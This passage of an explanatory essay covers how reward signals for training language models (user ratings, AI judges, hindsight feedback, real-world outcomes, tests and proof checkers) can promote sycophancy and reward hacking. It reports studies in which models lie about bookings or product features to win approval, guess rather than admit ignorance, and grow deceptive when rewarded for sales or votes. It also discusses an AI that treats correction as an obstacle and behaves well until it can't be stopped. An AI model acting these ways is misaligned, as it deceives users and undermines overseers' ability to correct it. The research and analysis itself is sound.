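- Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

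In all of these experiments, the researchers used simulated users that they had instructed to reward bad behavior. They describe one of their scenarios as unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn if some users respond this way, but they don't measure how many real users do.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

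*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI never published an experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

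According to OpenAI, the update's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

So users' approval was used twice, as a reward in training and as a test before release. A test that shares the reward's bias will pass the behavior that the reward encourages. The experts' impressions were vaguer, but the experts weren't judging replies to their own problems. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

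### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both what people thought of flattering advice and how it affected them. Participants considered a conflict with another person, either in a hypothetical chat or in a live conversation with an AI model. Some got a sycophantic model and others got a non-sycophantic one.

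People given the sycophantic model were 28% less willing to repair the conflict in the hypothetical chats and 10% less willing in the live ones. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

If the advice is meant to help people make up, then the advice that was rated higher here was worse. This may be a real case of the steep trade-off that lowered quality in the medical chatbot example. However, some participants were presumably in the right and had little to apologize for, and the study measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

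### Newer models

Later models may behave differently from the GPT-4o update. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that called for correction or at least caution. The models agreed when they shouldn't have at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average rate was 34.2% when the user signaled that disagreement was unwelcome and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

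They then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, as an assistant with a memory of past chats might. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini, an older model, and 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of a different user made little difference. As in the study by Williams and colleagues, the models adjusted to who was asking, though the effect here was much milder.

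The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so these percentages don't estimate how often it happens in normal use. Newer models have come out since. Developers of all these models use some form of preference training, yet a few of the models almost never agreed inappropriately. So such training evidently doesn't necessarily make a model sycophantic, though developers rarely publish enough about their methods to show what made the difference.

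### AI judges

Replacing human raters with AI models removes some of these problems, such as fatigue and the rater's wish to be told they were right in a quarrel, but good presentation can still raise the ratings an AI model gives.

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) collected 105,600 judgments from Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which scored the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. One task was to write an investor pitch for an education company in China. One model's answer projected fast growth from for-profit after-school tutoring, which China had banned in 2021. All three judges missed the ban. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its presentation.

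The researchers then made the judges write down relevant knowledge and their own likely biases before scoring. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini stayed at 9.9. Claude evidently had the knowledge it needed and hadn't used it, which is one of the three causes of misjudgment, and the better procedure partly fixed this.

Song and colleagues also found that the judges ranked the models' overall quality almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but agreed less about individual answers, with a correlation of 0.72. The lower figure is the relevant one because training rewards individual answers. Developers who check their AI judges only by comparing model rankings will overestimate the judges' reliability.

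When the judges had to write down their knowledge first, their agreement fell, for instance from 0.64 to 0.43 on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Song and colleagues attribute much of the original agreement to formatting, fluency and a confident tone. They may be right, but each judge in this condition also wrote its own scoring guide, which would lower agreement in any case. Without human scores for comparison, the study can't show which judgments were more accurate. The tutoring pitch and a few similar examples support their conclusion better than the correlations do. They also show a bias that adding judges doesn't remove, since Claude and Gemini made the same mistake.

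The instructions given to an AI judge can introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 desirable-sounding values. Although nobody had asked for sycophancy, Claude told the judge in the guide for "social harmony" to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers then trained one small model with the guide for that value and another with a guide that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite values.

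The gap is small, even though the researchers picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Another 20 values, chosen at random, had effects in both directions. But the gap appeared for all 20 of the values the researchers picked, and it grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points at the end.

### Paid annotators and users

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three collections of preferences from different kinds of raters. Chatbot Arena's votes come from users who compare answers to their own prompts. In Anthropic's published collection, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment, which was built to study differences in values, has annotators recruited in five countries. The table gives the preference for agreement in percentage points, and a negative number means raters preferred the less agreeable answer.

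| The user's claim | Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct factual claim | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Disputed moral or personal claim | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

On correct factual claims, Chatbot Arena's users and Anthropic's crowdworkers behaved almost identically. On invalid moral claims, users strongly preferred agreement, while crowdworkers barely preferred it or slightly disliked it. When the stakes were high, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among users and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among crowdworkers. This gap is what one would expect if people mainly want agreement about their own lives, but the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so the kind of rater may not explain all of it.

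Paid annotators are most likely to approve of bad answers when they don't have time to check them. The risk is greatest if the model can't easily find the right answer either, because it can then earn more reward only by arguing more convincingly. This was the situation in Wen's reading task, but when the task was rerun with the full story, a reward model trained on human preferences led to better answers.

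More time and expertise should help annotators but would help users less. Someone who asks about a quarrel usually knows the facts better than any annotator would, and may still prefer to hear that the other person was at fault. The model can also learn from the conversation what the user likes. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they reveal as much as a user does.

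Unlike annotators, users eventually find out what happened. A customer whose flight booking doesn't exist will learn this at the airport at the latest. But they will already have clicked thumbs-up at the end of the chat, when the booking still seemed fine.

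## Rewards taken from what happens afterwards

A customer who gets to the airport and learns that their flight booking doesn't exist would rate the chatbot that helped them very differently than they would have before. Liang and colleagues built reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) around this observation. They show raters what an answer led to before asking them to rate it. Other developers train directly on outcomes instead of ratings, such as whether a forecast came true or whether a reader clicked on an ad.

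### Foresight and hindsight

Raters give foresight feedback when they judge an answer before its results are known, and hindsight feedback when they judge it afterwards. A foresight rating depends on the rater's prediction of the results, and the answer can influence that prediction.

Liang and colleagues express this with two values. Let $s$ stand for the relevant facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and $z$ for the user's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s, z)$ is how well things turn out for the user, given the facts and what they decide to do. In simplified form, the two values are

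$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z) \, U(s, z), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s) \, U(s, z)$$

Here $b(s \mid z)$ is the probability a person gives to the facts after the conversation. $P(s)$ comes from a world model, an AI model that predicts what would happen without the conversation as input. In both formulas the conversation can change what the user does, as good advice should, but only the first formula also lets it change how likely a good result seems.

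In the shopping experiment, a customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the feature they need scores −1. If the product is suitable, the score is the lowest price among the suitable products on offer divided by the price the customer paid, so buying the cheapest one gives the maximum score of 1.

Suppose a customer needs 8K and none of the televisions has it. An honest assistant says so, and the customer buys nothing and gets a score of 0. A dishonest one says that the cheapest set has 8K. If the customer is 95% sure that this is true, their expected score from buying it is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9$. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they would prefer the dishonest assistant 71% of the time. Once they know that the set doesn't have 8K, their score for the purchase is −1, and they prefer the dishonest assistant only 27% of the time.

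This works with simulated results too. A world model's predictions may be wrong, but the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence them, because the world model is never given the assistant's answer. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts 20% of the time that the television has 8K. The lie then earns $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$ on average, which is worse than the 0 for honesty. The lie would earn more than honesty only if the world model were wrong more than half the time.

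A simulator that the answer can't influence may still be biased. If it predicts that taking ibuprofen every day is harmless, every simulated patient who follows the first headache reply will do well, and training will favor that reply. Training can therefore steer users toward actions whose predicted results are too good, even though it can't make the simulator's errors worse.

### The shopping experiment

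Liang and colleagues set the experiment in the kind of shop they later used in *Machine Bullshit*. Each customer chose among three products with eight features apiece. The assistants were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the results of their purchases and supplied the 10,000 comparisons used for training.

When the feedback came straight after the conversation, the Llama-2 assistant had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its customers' average utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Using Llama-2 itself as the world model made the simulated results less accurate, yet utility still reached 0.12. The researchers found the same pattern with assistants that recommended restaurants and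 online courses.

In these runs the customers learned only about the product they had bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In their example of how this can fail, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at \$950 and \$770. The assistant said that only the \$950 one did. The customer bought it, and would have been satisfied on learning that the racks were adjustable. The purchase has a utility score of $770/950 = 0.81$, but the customer had no way of discovering the 0.19 shortfall.

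In hindsight, people see what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. In a simulation, researchers can reveal the other products too, but a real patient who follows one piece of advice about headaches never finds out how the other advice would have worked.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then compared two versions of the Llama-3 assistant by testing them on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants picked questions from a short menu, read replies the assistant had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met their requirement, asked everyone for a second rating, and let buyers keep or return the product.

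| | Trained with RLHF | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two assistants by their ratings at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference and slightly favored the worse one. These ratings correlated with true utility among users of the RLHS assistant, but not detectably among users of the RLHF assistant.

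The study supports the theory well, but in a case that favors it. One sentence is enough to tell someone whether a television has 8K, and the participants learned this within minutes, without spending any money. The effects of bad medical advice can take months to appear, and even then the patient may not connect them to the advice.

People also tested the finished assistants but didn't train them. To justify using simulated raters, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and Llama's preference matched the majority every time. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a judge who agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would match it in all ten scenarios about 5% of the time.

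### Rewards from the environment

Silver and Sutton want to go further and take most of the reward from measurements of the world. They argue that an AI trained on expert judgments a thousand years ago would have explained physical problems in religious terms, and one trained 300 years ago would have explained them in Newton's. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against reality, and they think an AI trained only on human judgments would be stuck with the current one. Silver is now pursuing this idea at a new lab, which Huang and Lin describe in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as trying to build a system that discovers everything through its own experience.

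Users still help shape the reward in this proposal. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a reward by combining signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The AI learns by trial and error to increase this reward. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals as the lower level, which they say lets a little human feedback direct a lot of learning.

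A familiar objection from AI safety research is that a capable enough system will increase any such reward in ways nobody wants. A fitness assistant could fake the readings from the tracker, or force the user to exercise all day. Designers can use feedback from users to choose among combinations of signals, but that doesn't help if every combination rewards something terrible. Correcting the reward after each failure works with today's systems, but an AI that planned well enough would treat the correction as an obstacle, and might behave well until nobody could stop it.

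A tracker can record 10,000 steps from a walk or from being shaken, and a reward computed from the readings can't distinguish the two if all the readings are the same. The user may notice the difference and complain, but that safeguard depends on the user's judgment, which has the weaknesses that approval selection has elsewhere. The judgment should be more reliable here, though, because a user who has followed a fitness plan for three months knows more than a rater who has only read it.

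The claim that every combination is dangerous is harder to assess. It is based on examples and assumes a system that learns nearly all of its behavior by pursuing reward. Current language models learn much of their behavior from human writing, so they start with many ordinary human habits. But Silver and Sutton propose relying much more on reward, so the objection applies to their plan.

The possibility that a system could fake a step count is not a good argument for going back to ratings, because such a system could presumably also fool a rater. Small models have already learned to do that. Grounded rewards do add a problem, however. A reward measured after six months gives an AI a reason to make six-month plans, which people will find harder to check than a single answer. Measuring the reward after an hour avoids this but gives up the long-term benefits that Silver and Sutton want.

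The two-level reward is presented as a sketch, meant only to show that grounded rewards needn't conflict with human control. That claim holds, but the plan depends on people being able to correct the AI, and nothing in the sketch keeps a capable AI willing to accept correction.

### Forecasts

Forecasting is perhaps the cleanest example of a real outcome used as a reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability $p$ that the event would happen. Its reward was

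$$R = -(p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If the true probability is $q$, the average score is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The expected score is lowest when $p = q$, so the best strategy is to report the true probability. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30, regardless of how charming or certain the forecaster sounds.

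The researchers trained on 10,000 real questions and then added a much larger set of automatically generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, their best system scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the model they started from and 0.202 for o1, a much larger OpenAI model. Polymarket's prices did better than all of them, at 0.151. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

Rewarding honest forecasts didn't guarantee them, though. With a standard training algorithm, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. The cause was a step in the algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards.

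Suppose an event has a 95% chance, and the model answers 95% once and 100% once. The second answer scores better by 0.0025 if the event happens and worse by 0.0975 if it doesn't. The first answer is better on average because the rare loss is so much larger. But with two answers, dividing by the spread of their scores makes every difference count the same, and the overconfident answer scores better 19 times out of 20. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they added penalties for this.

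Questions about the past can be scored without waiting, but a model that remembers the event, or finds it online, can score well without forecasting anything. Turtel and colleagues limited the headlines by date and tested the model only on questions from after the training period. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search for its own evidence and used filters to block anything published too late. After training on more than 2,100 resolved questions, the model scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. If they calculated this score as Turtel and colleagues did, answering 50% every time would have beaten both models, so the questions were evidently very hard.

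Other researchers train on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) does this with a continuous stream of live questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses only questions that resolve after the model has answered, so that no search can find the result. The questions its researchers wrote themselves resolved within three to seven days.

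A single event is also a noisy signal, because something with a 70% chance either happens or doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore uses market prices in some cases as a stand-in for the true probability. A price of 70 cents on a bet that pays a dollar implies a 70% chance. This removes the luck of the single event but makes the reward depend on opinion again, though it is the opinion of traders who lose money when they are wrong.

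Forecasting avoids much of the difficulty because a forecast usually doesn't change the event it predicts. But advice is supposed to change what people do, so training on its results also rewards whatever gets people to act.

### Clicks, kept edits, sales and votes

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks on Facebook ads to train a language model that suggests ad texts. Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same picture and the same audience. The researchers took pairs of such texts, counted the one with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then used the reward model to train the language model, and added a penalty for length because the language model tended to write too much.

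In a ten-week trial, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or an earlier one that only imitated good ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with this model and 3.1% with the earlier one, a relative increase of 6.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). Advertisers with this model also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests they liked its output.

Clicks are real customer behavior, but advertisers mainly want purchases. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are so rare that their rate is much noisier. By a rough calculation, an advertiser needs to show each text about 124,000 times to distinguish reliably between click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, detecting the same relative difference in purchases would take about 6.4 million views per text.

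Noise in later outcomes therefore gives developers a reason to measure the reward sooner after someone reads the text. A click is an action, but the reader takes it after seeing only the ad. Jiang and colleagues describe each view as a small piece of human feedback, with thousands of people "rating" every ad. An ad that promises too much can get good ratings, and the reward does not depend on whether the promise is true.

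Other rewards of this kind also arrive before the result that matters:

| Reward | What has happened by then | What hasn't happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| Click on an ad | The reader liked the text | The reader has tried the product |
| Kept code edit | The programmer accepted the change | The code has run for months with real users |
| Sale | The customer paid | The customer has used the product |
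| Vote | The voter believed the candidate | The candidate has governed |

A coding tool can learn from whether programmers keep or reject its edits. Keeping an edit is a form of hindsight feedback if the programmer has run the code first, but ordinary approval if they accepted it at a glance. A tool rewarded for its acceptance rate could also raise that rate by suggesting only trivial changes that nobody would bother to reject.

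El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that training models to compete for sales and votes made them more deceptive. The television example shows why this might happen. If no set has 8K, an honest assistant loses the sale and a dishonest one makes it, so rewarding sales favors lying, just as rewarding immediate ratings does. The sale and the buyer's regret are both real consequences, but the sale comes first and is the seller's goal rather than the buyer's. Even a lasting consequence can be the wrong thing to reward if it benefits the company and harms the user.

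### Waiting for results

Measuring later would help with many of these cases, and Liang and colleagues prove that it helps in principle. Suppose each day of a user's future counts $\gamma$ times as much as the day before, and the best and worst possible days differ by $D$. If raters see the first $N$ days of results, everything after that can change the comparison between two answers by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} D}{1 - \gamma}$$

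This shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows, but sometimes slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is $99D$ without hindsight and still $40D$ with 90 days of hindsight. These are worst-case figures, and most advice about televisions shows its effects long before then. For advice about health or careers, a few days of hindsight may miss most of what matters.

Long waits also mean that a developer who updates a chatbot every month will get the three-month headache results for a version that no longer exists. The results would still be useful for training a reward model, as old ads were for Meta, if the new chatbot's advice resembles the old.

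### Which sentence deserves the credit

Even a reliable result doesn't show what caused it. A patient whose headaches stop may have followed the chatbot's advice, changed jobs or bought new glasses. Random assignment, as in Meta's trial, deals with this because the other causes average out between the groups. Comparing texts that ran with the same picture served a similar purpose in Meta's training data.

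In a long conversation, the developer also has to decide which of the chatbot's messages to reinforce. The simplest rule, which *Sotopia-RL* (2025) includes as a baseline, divides the final score equally among the messages. If the score is 8 and the chatbot wrote ten messages, each gets 0.8, including any that did harm.

*SAVOIR* (2026) instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each part adds over every possible order of adding the parts. Suppose a chatbot asks a question and then makes a recommendation. The result would be worth 0 with neither, 0 with only the question, 4 with only the recommendation, and 10 with both. The question adds 0 if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 3. The recommendation adds 4 if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, so it gets 7.

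This is fairer than an equal split, but somebody has to estimate what the recommendation would have achieved without the question. That prediction can be wrong in the same ways as a rater's. Five experts compared SAVOIR's reward model with Sotopia-RL's main one, not with the equal split. They thought SAVOIR's credit was fairer in 67.1% of cases and Sotopia-RL's in 15.7%. The experts judged whether the division looked sensible, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether it matches what each message caused. People's approval can therefore still influence training even when the final score is a measured outcome.

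### Who bears the bad results

Learning from consequences requires somebody to experience them. In the earlier example, a developer wanted to keep the best 10% of thousands of chatbot versions and tested each on ten patients. With 5,000 versions, 50,000 patients would take part, and 45,000 of them would get advice from versions the developer discarded. Not all of that advice would be harmful, but the patients would have good reason to ask whether anyone had told them about the test.

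Medical researchers face the same problem and deal with it through consent, independent review and rules for stopping a trial early. A developer could adopt these for a health chatbot, although they would make training slow and expensive. They are hard to combine with quietly testing thousands of variants on ordinary users.

Simulation avoids the harm, which is one reason Liang and colleagues give for using it. Historical records, such as the settled bets Turtel and colleagues used, avoid it too because the events have already happened. But records only cover what people have already tried, and a simulator is least reliable where there is little data to build it from. For new advice, where Silver and Sutton hope for the greatest gains, developers would have to run some real trials or rely partly on expert judgment.

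### Preregistered outcomes and helpful lies

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think AI should be judged by outcomes wherever people can observe them. A business plan should count as good if the business survives, and advice about a quarrel if it repairs the relationship. They want developers to preregister these measures, which means committing to them before seeing any results. Otherwise a company could look through dozens of measures afterwards and report the one that made its product look good.

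Preregistration prevents that kind of cheating but doesn't show that the chosen measure is right. For example, repairing the relationship is a sensible goal after most quarrels, but a bad one if the other person is violent. Kazeev and Phan answer that the user's goal should determine the measure, and that when people disagree about the goal, choosing one is a legitimate trade-off between values. This is reasonable, though users often don't know what they want until they see how things turn out.

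They also claim that an outcome, unlike a rater, "cannot be flattered". That is true of a settled forecast or a blood test, but less true of outcomes that people report, such as pain. A patient who trusts a confident chatbot may report feeling better for that reason alone.

Kazeev and Phan raise a more serious problem with their own proposal. Exaggerated confidence in a treatment can make patients more likely to stick to it, and an overly gloomy forecast can stop someone from starting a hopeless business. A system trained purely on outcomes could learn to tell such lies. Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism mirror images, because one deceives people to win their approval and the other to improve their results.

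Such a lie is possible in the headache example. A third reply could, like the second, advise the user to see a doctor about cutting down on ibuprofen, but promise that this won't hurt. If that promise leads more people to follow the advice, the reply could result in fewer headaches in the third month than the honest one. Judging replies by users' later welfare instead of by their text would then replace one misleading answer with another. The user would probably be healthier, but would have agreed to the plan based on a false promise and might not trust the next piece of advice.

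Kazeev and Phan would therefore make honesty a limit on how an AI may pursue good outcomes, so that no improvement in health could justify a false statement. The AI could still choose what to emphasize, as a considerate doctor does, for instance by explaining that the bad week usually passes. To enforce the limit, they suggest checking whether the confidence a model expresses matches its internal probabilities. *Machine Bullshit* makes a similar comparison for a shopping assistant that claimed features its table didn't support. The same check could catch the promise of a painless week, if the model's internal estimates are accurate and the developer can read them.

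## Tests and proof checkers as rewards

Finding out whether advice about headaches worked takes months, but a computer can often run a program or check a mathematical proof in seconds, and nobody gets hurt if the answer is wrong. Developers can therefore train a model on huge numbers of attempts at such tasks without asking for anyone's opinion of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this.

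### Comparing answers within a group

They first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting from a model that only continued text and using no human ratings. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model gets a question whose answer a program can check, such as a problem from a math contest.
2. It writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case.
3. A program gives each answer a reward, using an answer key for math and test cases for code.
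4. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and the group has $G$ answers, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

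where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two pass and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each passing answer has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$, and each failing one has an advantage of $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. As in the replicator equation, answers that score above the average become more common.

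More generally, if a share $p$ of the group passes, a passing answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 1 when half the answers pass and 3.87 when only one in 16 does. The algorithm therefore reinforces each correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. The model learns nothing from a question it always or never gets right, because all the rewards in the group are equal.

Dividing by the standard deviation is the same step that made a forecasting model overconfident. It does less harm here because a correct answer always passes, whereas a good forecast can score worse than a bad one by chance.

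Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to recheck its work, although the training did not directly reward either habit. Its answers also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The accuracy reward depended only on the final result, so unreadable reasoning did not lower it.

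For DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for wider use, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance. It also added reward models for helpfulness and safety, which brought back approval selection. DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for math and code because it found that models exploit them in long training runs. For the same reason, it used them for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. During that stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose from 78.1 to 79.8. The AIME gain was smaller partly because the model had already had so much training in math.

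### What each checker reads

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules, so a confident tone makes no difference. If the checker works and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, the theorem as stated follows from those definitions and axioms.

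The theorem may still differ from what somebody wanted to prove. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $3 - 5 = 0$. A model can prove in one line that $0 - n = 0$ for every natural number $n$, which most readers would call false. The proof is valid under Lean's definition of subtraction. If the developer fixes the statement in advance, the model can't swap in an easier one. But if the model itself translates a problem into Lean, somebody has to judge the translation, and a wrong one can look convincing.

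An answer key is a weaker check. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a careful deduction and a guess with invented reasoning get the same reward if they end in the same answer. This matters more when the answer is easy to guess. A blind guess is right one time in four on a question with four options, but only one time in a thousand on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

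The answer key also doesn't reward a model for admitting ignorance. Suppose the model can't answer a four-option question. In a group of eight replies, one is "I don't know" and seven are guesses, two of which are right by chance. The "I don't know" reply and the five wrong guesses each get an advantage of −0.58, while the two correct guesses each get 1.73. The average advantage for a guess is therefore $(2 \times 1.73 - 5 \times 0.58)/7 = 0.08$. Training makes guessing more common and "I don't know" less common, even though most of the guesses were wrong.

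A developer can fix this by deducting $w$ points for a wrong answer while giving 0 for "I don't know". A model that has a chance $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

$$p > \frac{w}{1 + w}$$

With a 1-point deduction for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected reward when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a 3-point deduction, the threshold is 75%. The deduction makes guessing rarer but doesn't detect it, because a model that guesses right still gets the full reward.

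A test suite checks only the cases someone wrote. Suppose a program must decide whether a year is a leap year, and the tests are 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by four passes all three but is wrong about 1900 and 2100. More tests help, but even a large number can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 2% of inputs, 34 randomly chosen tests have about a 50% chance ($0.98^{34}$) of missing it, and Wen and colleagues used about that many tests for each program.

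Tests can also reject good work. Programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, and OpenAI notes that such tests can be too strict for judging other solutions to the same problem.

### From passing tests to software people use

A code change can pass its tests and still fail later. The programmers who maintain the project may decline to merge it into the official code. If they do merge it, someone may later revert (undo) it. If it stays, it goes out in a release that people may not use.

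METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, studied whether maintainers would merge code that passes tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real problems in public software projects. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

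METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even then, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, which the tests should have caught.

The models may still be capable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise a change after the first review, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark for a different reason. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had increasingly been exposed to the benchmark's contents in training.

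The rejected human-written changes show that merging is a matter of judgment too. A maintainer is a kind of rater, but an expert with a stake in the decision, because they have to maintain the code they accept. The decisions in METR's study were hypothetical, so the reviewers had less at stake. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers thought the reviews were good.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how the benchmark grades each change, using tests the model hasn't seen and a list of criteria that a maintainer wrote. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 developers each spent over 40 hours per task on the second version. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Some criteria concern thoroughness.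 If a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough programmer would fix both, but tests written for the first would miss the second.

Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new version at its launch in October 2026. The tasks are also larger, so the stricter criteria explain only part of the drop. Cognition's audits often found subtle faults, including one security hole, in solutions that projects had merged, so expert approval doesn't guarantee that code is correct either.

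Reviewers' approval is also becoming less informative, because they have less time for each change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-written changes in a large sample from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, received no review. Other AI systems did much of the reviewing for the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have major AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers there wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure for changes made without AI was 46%, so the decline isn't specific to AI-assisted code.

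*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double the number of merged changes per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, active developers went from writing an average of 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

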